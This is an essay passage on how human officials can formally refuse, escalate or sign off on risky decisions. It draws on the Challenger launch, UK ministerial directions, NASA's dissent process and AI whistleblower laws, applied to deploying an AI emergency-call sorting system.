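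The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that evening from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, told NASA by telephone that it should not launch below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch, and Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favour. A senior manager then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat" and think like a manager. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

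NASA's managers had asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he could not. They also pointed out that gas had leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so cold was not the only cause. Lund later testified, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Nobody could show it would work, either. By the rule of three, the shuttle's 24 successful flights were compatible with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 8, and none of those flights had tested the seals in such cold. With so little evidence, the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case, as it did with the Chinook.

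The objection also never reached the officials in charge of the launch. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, spoke to the head of the shuttle programme that night about the weather at sea, but did not mention the O-rings. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer".

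In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan blames accepted routine more than deliberate pressure. Engineers and managers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, until it no longer alarmed them. In Vaughan's account, the managers were mostly following their usual rules about evidence and reporting on the evening before the launch. Some of the Commission's findings fit this account. After a seal failed in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy waived it for six consecutive flights without senior managers knowing.

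If Vaughan is right, protecting people who object is only part of the remedy, because once an AI company has released five models with the same open defeater, nobody there may think to object to the sixth.

### Making the superior sign

British central government has a formal way for a minister to overrule an official. Each department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers to Parliament for its use of public money. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* requires this official to check major proposals against four standards:

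- **Regularity:** the department has legal authority and the necessary approvals.
- **Propriety:** the proposal meets high standards of public conduct.
- **Value for money:** it compares well with the alternatives, including doing nothing.
- **Feasibility:** the department can carry it out accurately, sustainably and on time.

If a proposal fails one of these, the accounting officer first looks for a way to change it. If the minister still wants to go ahead, the official must ask for a written direction and then follow it "without further ado". The official also sends the papers to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee and the government's auditor, and normally publishes them. The minister is then accountable for the spending instead of the official (Institute for Government, 2021).

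In June 2020 ministers wanted to invest up to $500 million in OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite company. Sam Beckett, the acting head of the business department, objected in a letter to the minister, *OneWeb request for ministerial direction* (Beckett, 2020). Beckett accepted that there might be a commercial case, but noted that the Treasury had not had time to scrutinise a full business case or compare other investments. The central forecast was marginal, and the government could lose all the money it invested. Beckett could not confirm value for money, but considered the risks under the other three standards manageable. The minister replied the same day in *OneWeb ministerial direction* (Sharma, 2020), citing the wider benefits and formally directing Beckett to proceed.

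An official can ask for a direction even when they agree with the minister's decision. When the government took control of British Steel's furnaces in April 2025, the department's top official supported the decision but still asked for a direction because he could not vouch for its value or feasibility, according to Markson's *British Steel* (2025). Asking is easier for an official when the request need not imply that the minister is wrong.

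The four standards do not include safety, which is their main weakness when applied to an AI system. An official would have to argue that the department cannot implement an unproven system "accurately", or that the chance of failure makes it poor value. The first direction on feasibility came in 2018, over rushed preparations for new technical exams, according to *Ministerial Directions*, a set of examples on a website about the civil service. Safety law is a stronger ground for objecting, because a direction cannot make an unlawful act lawful. If the law requires a department to reduce a risk as far as reasonably practicable, a minister's direction cannot remove that duty.

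Directions also deter ministers less when the government is in a hurry. The Institute for Government counted 19 in 2020, up from an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. Some directions are secret, and the Treasury said in March 2026 that it does not publish information about them (Parallel Parliament, *Ministerial Powers*, 2026). The Public Accounts Committee should still receive the papers, but outside experts could not challenge the reasoning behind a secret direction on a military AI system.

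The head of operations at the ambulance service is too junior to be an accounting officer, but the service could adopt a similar rule. If the chief executive overrode a refusal, the chief executive would have to sign the risk acceptance personally and send it to the board along with the refusal. HM Treasury tells officials to consider whether a change in circumstances means they need a new direction, and the service could require a new signature for every update to the AI system. Having to sign might lead the chief executive to read the open defeaters first, though the signature itself would not make the system safer.

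### Appealing to somebody else

Officials can also appeal to somebody who does not answer to the manager they disagree with. NASA created such a route after it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes how it works at the agency's Goddard centre. "Technical authorities" in engineering, safety and medicine have their own funding and chain of command, separate from those of the managers responsible for cost and schedule.

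Anyone who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can file a formal dissent through this chain. The two sides agree on what the dispute is about, and each sets out the risks as it sees them. If they still disagree after a decision, the dissenter can appeal to successively higher levels, up to the head of NASA. The rules forbid retribution. The technical authority must also follow the dissent until it is resolved and make sure it is recorded, which makes it harder for a project to leave a dispute unsettled.

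NASA does not expect people to file a dissent over every disagreement. An older NASA guide, *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, gives a team member three options: agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or file a dissent.

If NASA had had this process in 1986, Boisjoly's objection might have got past Mulloy. It might still have failed, because NASA expects a dissenter to bring a "well-supported argument" based on data, and Boisjoly had already told NASA that he had too little data. Someone worried about an unbounded failure mode in an AI system has the same problem. An organisation that copies NASA's process should therefore accept missing evidence as a ground for dissent, and require the project's supporters to show that the evidence exists or is unnecessary.

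In an AI company, a safety researcher could use such a process to appeal a product manager's decision to someone more senior. But in many companies the final decision would belong to a chief executive who wants to release the model. The process also takes time, which a company about to release a model may not allow.

NASA's spaceflight rules add another protection when lives are at risk. The relevant technical authority must agree to the decision, the responsible manager must formally accept the risk, and the people who will face it, or their spokesperson, must formally consent. Nobody asked Challenger's crew about the O-rings, and the Commission also thought somebody should have told them about the ice on the launch pad, which could have made an emergency escape dangerous.

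Astronauts can be briefed and decline to fly, but a caller whose father has just collapsed cannot assess a call-sorting system before answering its first question. A patients' representative could consent on callers' behalf, as NASA's rule allows a spokesperson to do. That representative should come from the people most at risk, such as those who need an interpreter, because an average patient would probably benefit from the system. If a frontier model might help criminals attack hospitals, the public is at risk, and it is hard to say who could consent for them.

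### Protection for people inside AI companies

A right to object means little if the company can fire people for using it. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger. It protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

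The provision on reporting violations of SB 53 is probably more useful to someone worried about an unknown failure. The act requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so an employee can report that the company skipped a required step before release without having to show that a catastrophe is likely.

The protection is narrow, however. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on more general employment law. It does not cover telling a journalist. It also would not protect an employee of the ambulance service's supplier, because misjudged emergency calls are not the kind of catastrophe the act covers.

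Older federal laws protect some of the people SB 53 leaves out. They cover employees of the government and its contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Those contractors may include AI companies that sell to the Pentagon. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend protection to AI workers generally.

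The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and former staff, and in some cases people who go public, such as when an authority has failed to act on their report in time. But most duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. Until then, someone who reports a badly tested system for sorting emergency calls may have trouble identifying a breach of the Act.

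All these laws protect the person who objects, but a company can obey them fully, keep that person on its staff and still release the model.

### What a written refusal should contain

An unclear refusal is easy to overlook. On the morning of the Challenger launch, managers at Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, concluded that ice on the launch pad made it unsafe to fly. Rockwell's representative told NASA that the company "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not take this as a refusal, and the commission that investigated the accident found the statement ambiguous. The ice did not cause the accident, but NASA went ahead without realising that a contractor thought it should stop.

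The official should therefore first say what they refuse to accept, then explain why and what would change their answer. Suppose the chief executive of the ambulance service wants the AI system to sort all 200,000 calls, including the 10,000 a year from people who need an interpreter. The head of operations could refuse to accept it for those 10,000 calls and give four reasons and conditions.

| What to include | What the head of operations could write |
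|---|---|
| The unsupported claim | We are assuming that the system is at least as safe as our call-takers when a caller needs an interpreter. The supplier tested no such calls. |
| The evidence that would change the answer | 1,500 of these calls, with the system running silently and making no dangerous errors. That would limit its error rate to about 1 in 500, the call-takers' rate. |
| The limits for acceptable use | The system may sort other calls, with the agreed audits and a call-taker ready to take over. My signature covers nothing else. |
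| The cost of waiting | About eight weeks, 125 hours of a clinician's time, and at most 3 dangerous errors that the system might have prevented. |

Waiting eight weeks would do little harm because the refusal covers only these 10,000 calls. Call-takers make about 20 dangerous errors a year on them, so even a perfect system could prevent only about 3 in that time. Withholding the system from every caller for the same eight weeks would lead to about 29 more dangerous errors on the other calls, if the system makes errors at the tested limit.

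Thiokol's engineers might have done better if they had kept their request for a short delay separate from any proposal for a permanent rule. In their first call that evening, they favoured waiting until noon or the afternoon. By the second call they were proposing a limit of 53°F, and Mulloy objected that such a limit might prevent a launch until April. The two sides then argued about how to run the whole shuttle programme instead of whether to wait for a warmer day.

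The organisation should keep the refusal on file for as long as it uses the system, just as the US military's safety standard, as reproduced by AcqNotes, requires the government to keep the documents behind a risk acceptance for the life of the system. A successor who wants to reverse the decision would then have to say whether anybody had done the 1,500 calls.

### Resigning or staying

If the superior still insists, the official may have to choose between resigning and staying. The best argument for staying is that the official knows the system's weaknesses and can watch for them. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, also argued against the Challenger launch. Thiokol removed him from his job after he testified about it. Congress objected, and the company then put him in charge of redesigning the joint, work he could hardly have done if he had resigned.

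The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organisation loses its best critics when it most needs them. The superior can also replace an official who leaves with somebody more willing to sign. The Pentagon's responsible AI chief left in February 2026, and the department still signed its agreement with xAI later that month.

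Resigning shows outsiders that the official is serious, because it means giving up a job. The possibility of resignation also gives an official's objections more weight while he or she is still in the job. Resignation works only if the official can explain the reasons publicly. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take away departing employees' shares unless they promised not to criticise the company.

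Staying seems better if the superior will sign openly and the official can still monitor the system and report problems. Resignation is easier to justify if the superior hides the refusal from the board, or makes the official's job depend on signing a claim the official believes is unsupported.

Staying and signing is the worst choice, because other people will rely on the signature. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, told NASA on the evening before the Challenger launch that he could not recommend it, but later that night he signed the document recommending it. William Lucas, the director of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, heard the next morning that some people at Thiokol had advised against launching. When the Commission asked why he had not passed this on, he answered that he had seen the document with Kilminster's signature.
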